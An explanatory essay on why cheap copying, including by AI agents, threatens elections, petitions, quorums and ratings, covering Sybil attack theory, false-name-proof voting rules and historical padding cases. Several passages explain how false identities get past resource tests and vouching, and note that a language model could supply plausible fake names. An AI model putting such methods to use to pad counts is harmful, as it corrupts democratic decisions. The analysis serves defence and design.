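# Why cheap copying breaks institutions built on counting persons

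## What does an institution assume when it counts persons?

Many institutions settle questions by counting people. Elections count ballots, and petitions count signatures. A parliament or housing association needs a quorum, a minimum number of participating members, to make a valid decision. When government agencies invite public comment on draft rules, officials and newspapers notice how many people wrote in on each side. Online shops average their customers' scores. In each case, the number accurately represents a group of people only if each participant counted is a separate person.

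For most of history this condition held almost by default, because nobody could create adults on demand. Fraudsters had to bribe real people or forge names one at a time. Software has weakened the condition, first through cheap accounts and scripts and now through AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Anyone who can run one agent can, for more money, run a thousand. This makes it cheaper to pad a count, meaning to add voices that do not belong to separate, consenting persons. Padding is older than AI agents (millions of fake comments reached the US telecoms regulator during the net neutrality dispute of 2017), so the question is how cheaper padding affects institutions that had little need to guard against it.

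### What a count is for

People count voices for at least four reasons, and padding does not damage all of them in the same way.

One reason to count persons is to give each of them equal power. Peter Singer argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry summarises him, that when people insist on different ways of running their shared life, each in effect claims to be dictator over it. Equal votes are a compromise in which everyone gives up the same amount. A related view adds that citizens must be able to see that the procedure treats them as equals, since people judge their own and others' interests badly and would not trust a subtler scheme. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, deny that an equal say has any worth apart from the decisions it produces.

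Those philosophers may still want a count for its information. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct one of two options, and the voters' chances of being right are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as voters join, approaching certainty. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 97.7 percent of the time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 99.97 percent for this case, but the binomial formula gives the lower figure.) Independence is the harder condition to meet. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the same encyclopedia, explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee it, because voters who never speak to one another may still have read the same misleading report.

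A count can also reveal how strongly people feel. Ballots count equally however much voters care, and anyone can claim to care a great deal. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) models two candidates who know what each of three voters wants but not how much. Voters with intense preferences prove it through effort, such as attending a rally or writing letters, and the candidates sometimes side with an intense minority against a lukewarm majority. The signal works because people who care less do not find the effort worthwhile.

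Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, find a similar role for effort in what they call informal elections, such as protests and petitions, where no rule fixes what follows from the count and the audience draws its own conclusion. In their model, each citizen has some private evidence about which policy is better and finds turning up more or less burdensome. People who find it very burdensome stay at home whatever they believe, and people who enjoy protesting come whatever they believe. Only those in between act on their evidence, so the policy maker can learn only from their turnout. But the policy maker cannot distinguish them from activists, who ignore the evidence and whose number is random. Once that number varies by more than a threshold amount, turnout abruptly stops carrying any information. The analogy with padding is close but imperfect, because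 activists in the model add noise in no particular direction, whereas a padder pushes the count one way. Padding does harm because the policy maker does not know the size of that push and so cannot subtract it.

A count can also make a decision legitimate, so that the losers have reason to accept it. John Locke held that a political body must move in the direction of the greater force, which on a charitable reading means the greater number of members whose interests have equal worth. A quorum, for example, only entitles a meeting to decide for absent members. It doesn't show which option is better or how much anyone cares.

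### What the count takes for granted

All four uses depend on some plain facts about human beings. People are scarce, and nobody can produce more of them on demand. They are slow to make, since in most countries a person cannot vote until eighteen. They are distinct, each with a separate body and separate experiences. And each acts once, or an official with a list can at least hold them to it, because nobody can be at two polling stations at the same time.

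Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are discrete and easy to count. Even a modest AI system, they note, could easily split into several, and its numbers would be limited only by the available computing power. They are writing about AI systems that might one day qualify as persons, and do not think any existing system does. But the same counting problem arises with agents that are mere tools if the institution counts their input.

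If persons, or things that pass for them, stop being scarce, a count measures money as well as support. Power becomes less equal, and the count becomes weaker evidence of strong feeling, because ten thousand letters no longer show that ten thousand people took the time to write. The count might still be informative. In Condorcet's setting, an extra voter, human or not, makes the majority more reliable if that voter is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others.

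The slow growth of an electorate mainly protects the legitimacy of its votes. An electorate that takes a generation to grow cannot double between the announcement of a vote and the vote itself, so the people who decide are roughly the people who must live with the result. Without that delay, a faction can see how many votes it lacks and create enough new voters before the polls close.

Distinctness matters most when an institution counts people to gather information. A thousand copies of one agent share its mistakes and may add little more than a single opinion, but readers who take them for separate people will give their agreement too much weight. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of this effect. Distinctness matters much less when the aim is to give people equal power. Identical twins who agree about everything still have two votes,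 and few people think that unfair.

The assumption that each person acts only once is the one essential to equal power. If one citizen votes twice, power is no longer equal, even if every other voter is real and independent. The result also loses legitimacy once the losers find out, since they may have lost to the smaller group. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that equal votes also presuppose citizens of roughly equal cognitive capacity, an assumption that unequal access to AI weakens. This concern is about how well each person can use a single vote, and it would remain even if nobody inflated a count.

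### Five institutions compared

Institutions differ in how far they check these assumptions. Rules vary between countries and platforms, so the table gives common arrangements.

| Institution | What it adds up | Who checks identity, and when | What the number decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Ballots from registered voters | Election officials, at registration and often again when they issue or accept a ballot | The winner, under a rule fixed beforehand |
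| Petition | Signatures | Officials or the host website, at signing or afterwards, sometimes only on a sample | Whether the petition reaches a threshold for a reply, a debate or a ballot; without a threshold, nothing directly |
| Public comment | Written submissions | Often nobody, unless someone complains later | Formally nothing, though the totals can sway officials and the press |
| Quorum | Members present or voting | The chair or secretary, against a membership list, at the meeting | Whether the decision is valid |
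| Ratings | Scores from accounts | The platform, at sign-up or purchase, with fraud screening afterwards | The average and the ranking that other users see |

Elections give the count the most weight and check identity earliest. Public comment is at the opposite extreme on both, because an agency that wants to hear arguments has little reason to ask for proof of identity from the people who make them. This becomes a problem when someone treats the number of comments as a poll. Even then, fake comments have to mislead people to have an effect, while fake ballots that get past officials change the result directly.

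### The price of a voice

How much padding would it take? Let n honest people take part in a simple majority vote, and let a share s of them, below one half, support a proposal. It has sn voices in favour and (1−s)n against. A padder who adds x voices in favour wins when sn + x exceeds (1−s)n, that is, when

x > n(1−2s).

If 10,000 honest voices are counted and 40 percent support a proposal, it loses 4,000 to 6,000, and someone padding the count needs just over 2,000 extra voices to reverse the result. At 49 percent support, they need just over 200. Padding therefore takes fewer extra voices when the contest is close, and for a given level of support, the number needed grows in proportion to honest turnout. Where a petition or quorum has a fixed threshold, the number needed is only the difference between the threshold and the honest total.

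The bill depends on the price per voice, meaning what it costs to add one more accepted voice:

price = cost of making the identity + (chance of being caught × fine).

An identity here is a name, account or key under which someone takes part. The cost of getting a false identity accepted includes the failed attempts. If a check stops nine false identities in ten, someone padding the count pays for ten attempts, on average, for each one accepted.

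Some invented figures show how the cost of an identity and the expected punishment combine. On a website that asks only for an e-mail address, an identity costs 50 cents, the chance of detection is one in a thousand, and the fine is $100. The price per voice is then 60 cents, and 2,001 voices cost about $1,200. If automation cuts the cost of an identity to one cent, the price drops to 11 cents and the total to about $220. In an election, false papers cost $50, the chance of detection is 5 percent, and the punishment is as unwelcome as a $10,000 fine. The price per voice is $550, and the total is about $1.1 million. If automation makes the false papers almost free, the total is still about $1 million, because nearly all of it was expected punishment. Cheap copying therefore affects counts that rely on the tedium of making accounts far more than counts that rely on a credible threat of prosecution.

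The formula treats each voice as a separate gamble, which slightly overstates the padder's prospects. People who pad a count tend to use the same tools for the whole batch, so an investigator who spots the pattern can strike out every false voice at once. The formula also ignores that some fines can't be collected, for example because the padder is abroad, in which case the second term shrinks towards zero.

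An institution can also make cheating harder by raising its threshold, but this burdens honest people too. *Slacktivism* (Ginzburg, 2019) models online petitions that trigger a political outcome once they gather enough signatures. In the model, when the population is very large and signing takes little effort, a higher quota draws more signatures and leaves citizens worse off overall.

### Agents, copies and identities

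A current AI agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The software, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call scaffolding, gives the model memory, tools and a way to carry out a plan. The agent must run on hardware to act, and multiple instances can work at the same time.

For counting purposes, a copy is another running instance of the same agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes between copying the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), and the agent's whole conversation so far. Copies that share only weights have the same abilities and habits but may have quite different tasks. Copies that also share the conversation begin with the same task and memories, and diverge only as they work. A customer of an AI company can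 get more copies without duplicating any weights, by opening another session on the company's servers. Copying is nearly free, but running the copies is not, so the price per voice should include the computing bill.

Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the seventeen are one agent or seventeen. For legal liability, they would treat instances that share a coherent bundle of goals as one agent. Elections have never counted humans that way, since spouses who share the same goals still have a vote each. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simulation in which a copied planning skill completes the same tasks under three sets of institutional rules. Across 64 attempts, the technical record was identical under all three, but the rules differed on who existed, who owed the work and who received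 the credit. Someone therefore has to write a rule for counting participants, because an engineer could not determine their number by examining the machine.

Copies are distinct from identities, since fifty copies can work behind one account and one person can hold fifty accounts. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many identities to be counted many times. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, is the standard treatment of the problem. It is about computer networks, not elections, and in particular networks that protect themselves by relying on several machines at once. Such a network cannot observe the machines directly, which Douceur calls entities, and deals only with the identities they present. A user who stores a file with three identities, in case one of them fails, may have given it three times to the same machine.

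## Why can a system not tell many agents from one agent with many names?

Douceur asks how members of a computer network could tell, from messages alone, whether two identities belong to one party or two. The setting favours the defenders. Any member can broadcast a message that everyone else receives within a fixed time, and no attacker can block the channel. Members can also sign messages with a secret key, so nobody can steal an established identity. Honest members present one identity each, while attackers present as many as they can. An attack that succeeds under these conditions should also succeed on the real internet, where attackers can do more.

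Signatures don't solve the problem, because they only link messages to a key. Anyone can generate a second key as easily as the first, and messages signed with the two keys look no more alike than messages from two strangers. A member can therefore learn about a newcomer from three sources: a trusted authority, the member's own tests, and the word of other members. Douceur proves four lemmas about the last two.

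### Testing a stranger's resources

Two remote identities can show that they are separate only by doing something together that one party could not do alone. Douceur describes three tests of this kind. To test connection capacity, a member can ask each identity for a reply and ignore any that miss a short deadline. To test storage, the member can send each identity a large block of random data and later ask for excerpts. To test computing power, the member can set each identity a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and almost none to check. The identity must find a string that, when combined with a fresh random number and put through a scrambling function, gives a result ending in a set number of zeros. It can find one only by trial and error, and each further zero doubles the expected work.

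By the first lemma, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can present ρ identities, rounded down, because the test must be easy enough for that member to pass. Suppose a network has 100 honest computers of the minimum power, and each identity must solve a puzzle that takes such a computer the full minute allowed. An attacker with 50 times the minimum power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and gain 50 identities, a third of the total of 150. If the honest members split 60 to 40 on some question, the attacker can make the minority win by 90 to 60. Doubling the difficulty of the puzzle would cut the attacker to 25 identities but also shut out every honest member.

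*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) points out that nearly all the standard methods for coping with misbehaving machines require at least two thirds of the participants to be honest. Here one attacker among 101 parties is enough to reach that limit. The lemma also implies that someone who rents enough hardware to run fifty AI agents can pass fifty resource tests without any trickery, because each agent really does have its own computing power. The tests measure how much hardware is present, but not who is paying for it.

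According to the second lemma, members must test all identities at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same machine to pass under another. In the example, even a computer of minimum power could collect 1,440 identities a day. Honest people join at all hours, so a real network would have to retest everybody whenever somebody arrived, or admit newcomers only at fixed times. Storage tests partly avoid this problem, since members can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data and expel any identity that has deleted it. But this works only if the test data fill most of each honest member's disk.

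Tests of human effort have similar problems. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, can slow down a script that registers accounts in bulk, but one person can solve many of them. Attackers can also repost the puzzles on their own websites for visitors to solve. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes attempts to build a memory test that a person could pass once but would be too confused to pass again. In studies with volunteers, the results were far too unreliable for practical use.

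### Letting members vouch for newcomers

Testing everyone is laborious, so members might share the work by accepting any newcomer vouched for by q existing identities. By the third lemma, a group of attackers can then add unlimited identities if the group has at least q members, or if its combined resources match those of q minimum-power machines plus one more for each attacker. If q is 20, the attacker from the example has far more than the 21 machines' worth of power needed. The attacker can get 20 false identities accepted by solving puzzles, then use them to vouch for any number of others without solving more. Raising q to 60 would stop this attacker but not two of them working together, and an honest newcomer would have to persuade 60 members to vouch for them.

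Vouching also fails if members test newcomers at different times (the fourth lemma). Suppose 1,000 honest members each choose when to test, with q still at 20. An attacker with a single minimum-power machine can divide them into 50 groups of 20 and present a different identity to each group in turn. Douceur shows how to merge the 20 testers' puzzles into one, so the machine can satisfy a whole group at once. 20 honest members then vouch for each identity, so everyone accepts all 50. In general, the number of identities the attacker gets is the number of honest members divided by q, rounded down.

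Without an authority, a network can limit false identities only under three conditions. All parties must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test every identity at the same time, and the number of parties required to vouch for an identity must exceed the number of attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network and concludes that a central authority has to certify that each party has one identity. Designers can depend on such an authority without noticing. A system that treats each internet address as one member relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and a change in how addresses work can weaken its security.

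In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Levine, Shields and Margolin review 90 papers that mention the problem and find that certification is the most commonly cited remedy. They point out that Douceur offers no way to ensure that the authority gives each person only one certificate, and in practice somebody has to check people by hand or face to face. They also report a corresponding theorem by Cheng and Friedman about reputation scores that depend only on who trusts whom. Douceur's lemmas apply only to strangers who meet remotely, whereas an official who sees voters in person has evidence that no message could provide.

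### Friendship as a scarce resource

Requiring computing power is a poor way to limit false identities because anyone with money can buy more of it. SybilGuard, designed by Yu and colleagues, relies on trust between people instead. It treats members as points in a network, with a line between two points if their owners know and trust each other. An attacker can create thousands of false points and connect them to one another at will, but must deceive a real person to get each line to an honest member.

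When a member judges a newcomer, each traces a path of fixed length through the map from their own point, and the member accepts the newcomer only if the two paths cross. Paths from false identities can reach the honest region only through lines the attacker won by deceit, and all paths that enter by the same line then follow the same track. A member can therefore cap the number of identities accepted through any one line at the length of the path, which was about 2,000 steps in a simulated network of a million members.

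The system could therefore accept up to about 22,000 false identities from an attacker who has deceived eleven people. That may be tolerable for storing backup files, a use Yu and colleagues had in mind, since most copies of a file would still be on honest machines. But in a vote among a million honest members with 49 percent in favour, 22,000 false votes would be enough to reverse the result.

SybilGuard depends on false identities having few links to honest people. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) checked this on Renren, then the largest social network in China, using about 660,000 accounts that the company had banned as fake. More than 70 percent had no link to any other fake account. They had befriended ordinary users, who accepted about a quarter of their requests. The largest cluster of connected fakes had about 135,000 links among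 its own members and 9.8 million to ordinary users. Yang and colleagues conclude that defences of this type are unlikely to work on such networks. The finding doesn't refute SybilGuard's mathematics, because friendship on Renren was much looser than the trust the method requires. But few online communities have a record of stronger ties to use.

Renren had more success by watching how accounts behaved. In a test sample, a limit of 40 friend requests an hour would have caught about 70 percent of the fake accounts and no genuine users. A detector that combined several such signs led to about 100,000 bans in six months. The detector needed the company's full activity logs, which only a central operator has.

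### Voting rules that make extra names useless

An institution that cannot keep out false identities might still try to remove the incentive to use them. Economists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under extra identities. Majority rule fails this test because enough extra votes can reverse any result. Drawing one ballot at random and electing the candidate it names also fails, because each extra identity raises a voter's chance of having one of their ballots drawn.

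Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out exactly which rules pass. Conitzer allows rules to use chance and requires three properties:

- **Participation:** no voter ever does better by staying away.
- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all the options alike.
- **False-name-proofness:** no voter ever does better by casting additional votes, whether or not they match the first.

If a voting rule for two options, A and B, satisfies participation, false-name-proofness and neutrality, then A wins with probability one half even when it has 100 votes and B has one. Let P(a, b) be the probability that A wins when A has a votes and B has b. Participation means that another vote for A can never lower this probability. False-name-proofness means that, once A has one vote, another can never raise it. So votes for A after the first change nothing, and P(100, 1) must equal P(1, 1), which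 is one half by neutrality.

The best rule available elects an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise flips a coin. A single dissenter among 101 voters therefore leaves the result to chance, even if nobody tries to cheat.

Conitzer proves that, for any number of options, the surviving rules all have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins, and if not, the rule flips a fair coin between them. Even if all voters rank A first among ten options, the best of these rules picks A only 20 percent of the time, because A must be one of the two drawn to win.

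Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study a weaker requirement, that voters never gain by repeating their own ballot. They prove that no deterministic rule satisfies it together with participation and neutrality. Much of the conflict comes from ties, because when two voters disagree, a deterministic rule must favour one of the voters or one of the options. Conitzer's result is more damaging because it also applies to rules that use chance.

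More voting rules withstand false names when a group chooses a set of things and each voter judges every item on its own merits. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report that the group can then accept an item if at least one person votes for it, or only if everyone does. For example, a club can admit every applicant to whom no member objects. A member gains nothing by repeating an objection under other names, because one objection is enough to block an applicant. But an outsider who joins under even one false name also gets a veto.

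### When extra votes cost something

Conitzer's theorem assumes that additional votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give each voter one free vote and charge c for each further one, where c is a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Under majority rule, one extra vote in a tied contest raises the voter's chance of winning from a half to 1, so cheating pays unless c is at least a half. Their own rule spreads that gain over many votes. An option wins outright if it gets every vote. Otherwise the leading option wins with probability

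½ + c × (lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. An additional vote never raises a voter's chance by more than c, so it is never worth buying. With c at 0.15, an option that leads by four votes to two wins 80 percent of the time, and a lead of four votes makes victory certain. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other rule for two options with the same properties follows the majority more closely. They also prove that the probability of electing the majority's choice approaches 1 as the electorate grows. The rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), and large electorates seldom divide that evenly.

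For any actual electorate, however, much depends on c, the cost of an extra identity divided by the value of winning. Suppose 10,000 honest voters in an online poll split 6,000 to 4,000, and winning is worth $1,000 to each of them. If an extra identity costs 60 cents, c is 0.0006 and any lead of more than 833 votes is decisive. If automation cuts the price to 11 cents, c falls to 0.00011, and the majority's 2,000-vote lead gives it only a 72 percent chance of winning. If the organisers must also deter someone to whom winning is worth $100,000, that chance falls to barely above 50 percent. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) explains that the rule has to allow for the lowest cost any voter might face.

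The same article also covers identities that get cheaper in bulk. Let C(t) be the total cost of t identities, again as a fraction of what winning is worth. When the lead is too small to be decisive, an option that leads by a votes to b wins with probability ½ + C(a) − C(b). Suppose each doubling of the number of identities costs 0.05, so that 32 identities cost 0.25 and 64 cost 0.30. An option that leads by 64 votes to 32 then wins only 55 percent of the time, whereas it would be certain to win if every extra identity cost 0.05. Software tends to produce such bulk discounts because writing a script that creates accounts takes far more work than running it again.

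Allies can also split the cost of extra votes. Suppose a contest is tied at two votes each and c is 0.15. If both supporters of A cast one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50 to 80 percent, so each of them gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also deters such deals, but if c is 0.01 and each voter prefers A with a probability between one third and two thirds, the rule contradicts the majority at least 49 percent of the time in very large electorates. This result assumes that allies can make binding agreements to split the cost, which is plausible for an organised campaign but less so for scattered strangers.

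All these results require that extra votes never benefit the voter who casts them, whatever everyone else does. Wagman and Conitzer mention a weaker standard, which requires only that cheating not help on average, given what voters expect of one another. They did not study it, so better rules may exist for voters who are unsure how close the contest is.

### Checking only some of the voters

The theorems also assume that nobody checks who is voting. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a way to restore majority rule by checking only some voters after the count. The organisers ask supporters of the winning option to prove their identity, selecting one more supporter than the losing option has votes. Each person can prove only one identity. The organisers remove any identity that fails to respond and repeat the process with the remaining votes.

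Suppose 4,000 people support a proposal, 6,000 oppose it, and someone adds 2,001 false votes in favour. The proposal leads by 6,001 to 6,000, so the organisers ask all 6,001 apparent supporters for proof of identity, and 2,001 do not respond. The opponents now lead by 6,000 to 4,000, and the proposal fails once 4,001 of them have proved who they are. A landslide without false votes needs far fewer checks. If 9,000 people vote for a proposal and 1,000 against, checking 1,001 supporters is enough.

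The procedure relies on honest voters to answer when asked, and those who ignore the request lose their votes. It also requires proof that each person can hold only once, so the organisers still need Douceur's central certifier, though they consult it less often. Many people would refuse to give an official identity number for an online poll, which is one reason for the interest in personhood credentials. These are digital tokens that prove their holder is one real person without revealing which one.

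## How have votes, petitions and quorums been padded, and what stopped it?

People padded counts long before computers, and their success depended on what officials checked before counting someone. When an organisation required only a payment to vote, people with money paid for extra voters.

### Borrowed shares and invented members

The East India Company, a British trading company that was taking control of Bengal in the 1760s, let its shareholders debate policy and elect 24 directors every year. Anyone with £500 of stock had one vote, even if they had held it for only an hour, and owning more stock brought no extra votes. Rich shareholders therefore had a reason to divide their stock into £500 parcels and put each in a friend's name. The friend would vote as instructed and then return the stock.

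Robert Clive, who had made a fortune in Bengal, wanted to break the faction that ran the East India Company. According to Macaulay's *Lord Clive* (1840), he spent £100,000 on company stock and divided it among friends who would vote with him. At face value, that was enough stock for 200 votes. Other shareholders did the same on a smaller scale, but Clive's side lost the election of 1763.

In 1767 Parliament made splitting stock more expensive by barring shareholders from voting until they had held their stock for six months. If a faction could borrow stock for 5 percent of its value a year, borrowing enough for one vote would cost about £0.07 for a day but £12.50 for six months. For 200 votes, the cost would rise from £14 to £2,500. Factions went on splitting stock, but they had to start half a year before the election and risk a fall in the share price in the meantime. Parliament tightened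 the rules again in 1773.

The holding period also stopped factions from creating voters at the last minute. An online association can do the same by making new members wait before they vote. But it cannot easily make extra votes as expensive, because keeping an idle account for six months costs almost nothing, while the holding period tied up £500 per vote.

The Hugo Awards, the best-known prizes in science fiction, had a similar weakness in 2024. Anyone who buys a membership in the World Science Fiction Society can vote for them. The society's constitution allows only "natural persons" (humans, not companies) to vote, and gives each of them one ballot. The administrators at Glasgow 2024 (2024) threw out 377 of the 3,813 final ballots, about one in ten. Many of the 377 favoured a single finalist, who would have won their category if those ballots had counted. The administrators found no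 evidence that this finalist knew about the fraud, and did not disqualify the finalist.

The culprits were careless in choosing names. One run of voters had surnames that differed only in the first letter, which advanced in alphabetical order. Another run had names that were translations of consecutive numbers. A language model can easily supply 377 plausible names, so the next padder could avoid this mistake. The voting pattern is harder to hide because padding must favour somebody, and the administrators had never seen a pattern like this one for any other finalist. But a padder could make the pattern less obvious by adding fewer votes, at least in a close contest.

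The administrators also received a confidential report that someone had sponsored memberships for large numbers of people, refunding the fee once they confirmed they had voted as the sponsor wished. If those people were real, this would be closer to bribery than to padding. Glasgow 2024 removed only votes the team had positively identified as not coming from natural persons, so votes from real people with refunded fees may have stayed in the count. Outsiders could not check because the society had no independent audit system and the team kept the raw data confidential to protect voters' privacy.

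### Why public elections are harder to pad

Public elections had the same problem as the East India Company when the right to vote depended on owning property. English landowners divided their estates into parcels just large enough to carry a vote and transferred them to dependants, who became known as faggot voters. Modern electorates consist of adults regardless of property, so dividing an estate no longer creates votes, and officials list voters in advance on an electoral roll.

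A voter roll moves the identity check to registration, when officials are not in a hurry. To add a false vote, someone must either get an invented resident past whatever checks officials make or use the name of someone already on the roll. The roll also limits the count, since a district with 1,000 registered voters cannot return 1,001 ballots without someone noticing.

Voting under other people's names is risky because the real voters may turn up. Suppose a padder sends people to vote under 200 names, chosen so carefully that each real owner has only a 5 percent chance of voting. On average, ten owners will arrive to find that somebody has voted in their place. If the 200 owners decide independently whether to vote, the chance that none arrives is about 1 in 28,500. Officials might mistake one complaint for a clerk's error, but ten would probably prompt an investigation.

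Each false vote can also be a separate crime, and at a polling station somebody has to commit it in person, which software cannot do. Someone who wants 2,000 false votes must recruit helpers who might talk, or send the same few people to many polling stations. Postal voting doesn't require anyone to appear in person, so it relies more on an accurate roll and on checks of the returned ballots.

Political parties, trade unions and professional associations have less protection when they hold ballots online. Their electorate is the membership list, and an applicant may be able to join it with a fee and an e-mail address. A voting link sent to that address proves only that somebody controls the inbox. Many organisations can threaten a cheat with little more than expulsion, which is no deterrent when the member is invented. A party that lets people join and vote during a leadership contest has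 the same weakness as the East India Company before 1767, when a new buyer of £500 of stock could vote without a waiting period. Party membership usually costs much less than that.

### Pug Nose and the Duke of Wellington

Petitions traditionally had no roll of eligible signers. On 10 April 1848 the Chartists, a working-class movement that demanded votes for all men, presented a petition to the House of Commons. Feargus O'Connor, the MP who brought it, said it carried 5,706,000 names. Three days later a committee reported that 13 clerks had spent more than 17 hours counting the names and found 1,975,496.

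The committee's report, printed in Hansard's official record of the debate, *The Chartist Petition*, described many consecutive sheets signed in the same handwriting. Someone had signed for the Queen as "Victoria Rex", and others as the Duke of Wellington, "Pug Nose" and "No Cheese". The clerks' total included such entries, so the number of genuine supporters must have been even lower.

O'Connor replied that 13 clerks could not have counted so many names in the time. His objection had some force, since each clerk would have had to count about 150 names a minute for 17 hours without a break, so the committee's exact figure may rest partly on estimates. But O'Connor's own figure of 5.7 million was much less plausible. Another MP, Cripps, pointed out that England had no more than seven million males over 15, and that women accounted for only 8,200 of every 100,000 names on the sheets examined.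 If all 5.7 million signatures had been genuine, about 5.2 million would have come from men, equal to three quarters of that male population. Some signers lived elsewhere in the British Isles, but the proportion is still hard to believe.

Cripps also reported that someone had written on one sheet, "We could not get paid for any more to-day." Cripps fiercely opposed O'Connor, so the story deserves some caution. If it is true, at least some collectors were paid for names, which would explain why they cared so little whose names they collected.

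No rule attached any consequence to the number of signatures, so exaggerating it could work only by impressing people, and it had the opposite effect. Sir Robert Inglis, a Conservative MP, said that a petition with a tenth or a twentieth of the claimed signatures would have been worth much more in other circumstances. O'Connor suggested that spies had planted the absurd names. Nothing in the debate supports this, but the tactic would make sense, because an opponent can discredit a petition by adding a few hundred ridiculous signatures, which is far less work than organising a rival petition.

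Inglis proposed requiring every signer to give an occupation and an address. An official can visit the address and ask about the signature, and a forger has to invent details that might be found to be false, though an address does not prove that a signature is real.

### Signatures from Antarctica

In June 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union, a petition on Parliament's website for a second referendum gathered more than three million signatures. *Bots Sign Online Petition For Second EU Referendum Post Brexit* (Dark Reading, 2016) reported that thousands came from places such as Vatican City, Antarctica and North Korea. It attributed many of these to automated programs and said the website had no way to filter them out.

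City AM's *Petition signatures quickly removed after fraud investigation* reports that the committee responsible for petitions confirmed it had removed tens of thousands of signatures from the petition for a second EU referendum, two and a half hours after announcing an investigation. Parliament gave the total as 77,000 when it rejected a later petition, *An authenticity check on people supporting petition for 2nd EU referendum*. The fakes made no formal difference, because they were less than 3 percent of the signatures and the petition had many times the number needed to be considered for debate. Helen Jones, the committee's chair, warned the people adding fake signatures that they were undermining the cause they pretended to support.

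These fakes were removed quickly, which suggests they were easy to find. On a petition for British citizens and residents, a signature from Antarctica is easier to spot than a false one with a British internet address and a real postcode. The 77,000 were therefore the crudest of the false signatures, and nobody knows how many better ones remained.

By 2019 Parliament had more checks in place. *Scrap the petition to Revoke Article 50* complained about false names on a petition to cancel Britain's departure from the European Union. In rejecting it, officials said that they used automatic and manual methods to block bots and disposable e-mail addresses, and monitored the pattern of signing over time. They also said that they do not tell people when an attempt at fraud has failed. This secrecy is useful because padders who can see which signatures are rejected can adjust their methods until none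 are, but it also prevents the public from judging how well the checks work.

### Forged signatures in Switzerland

In Switzerland, a petition known as a popular initiative can force a national vote on a change to the constitution if it gathers 100,000 valid signatures within 18 months. Volunteers often collect the signatures, but some campaigns hire companies and pay them per signature, as The Local explained in *Swiss signature scandal* (2024).

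Paying collectors per signature gives them a motive to forge even if they have no interest in the cause, and the campaign that hires them may be the victim. Service Citoyen, an association gathering signatures for its own initiative, noticed irregularities in a company's lists and filed a criminal complaint in June 2023. The allegations became a national scandal when journalists published them in September 2024, according to International IDEA's *Authorities investigate forgery of signatures for federal popular initiatives* (2024).

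In January 2026 Swiss police searched premises linked to paid collection firms. The investigation concerned about 30,000 suspicious signatures that officials had flagged since 2022 on around 20 initiatives, according to Reuters in *Switzerland probes suspected forgery of signatures for popular initiatives* (2026). That is an average of 1,500 per initiative, or 1.5 percent of the 100,000 required, but the signatures were unevenly spread. Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities file criminal complaint for false signatures* reported that a single complaint covered about 21,000 signatures for five initiatives, an average of 4,200 each. Losing that many would put an initiative with 103,000 signatures below the threshold, though not one with 110,000.

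The Federal Chancellery, which supervises initiatives, said after the scandal broke that it had no evidence that any initiative had reached a vote because of forged signatures. Swissinfo reasonably questioned how reassuring this was, since the Chancellery could know only about forgeries that somebody had spotted. If a forger uses a real voter's details, officials who check the electoral roll will find the name there, because the roll shows only who is eligible to sign.

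The Chancellery responded by tightening the rules for valid signatures. Swissinfo's *Switzerland cracks down on fake referendum signatures* reports that officials now reject entries where one person filled in a relative's name before the relative signed, as some Swiss households used to do. The rule slows bulk forgery and gives investigators more handwriting to compare, but it also invalidates some genuine signatures.

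Both effects seem to have followed. In an interview quoted in Swissinfo's *Measures against Swiss 'signatures scam' appear to have an effect*, Viktor Rossi, head of the Chancellery, said that suspected forgeries had fallen again and that the peak had probably passed. The drop could also mean that forgeries had become more skilful, though the timing favours Rossi's explanation. The Foundation for Direct Democracy, a Swiss campaign organisation, complained that the tighter rules were hitting the wrong people (Leuenberger, *Unterschriften-Bschiss*, 2026). By November 2026, officials had allegedly struck out 10,000 signatures that would once have counted (Bernet, *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»*, 2026).

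A few thousand signatures can decide whether Switzerland votes on a proposal. In October 2026 an initiative to let people install solar plants without planning permission failed. Its organisers had claimed 117,500 signatures, but officials found nearly 20,000 of them invalid, Corriere del Ticino reported in *Impianti solari senza autorizzazione, iniziativa fallita* (2026). If the organisers' count was correct, they were fewer than 2,500 short of the 100,000 required. The invalid signatures were not necessarily forged, since officials also reject duplicates and signatures from people with no right to vote.

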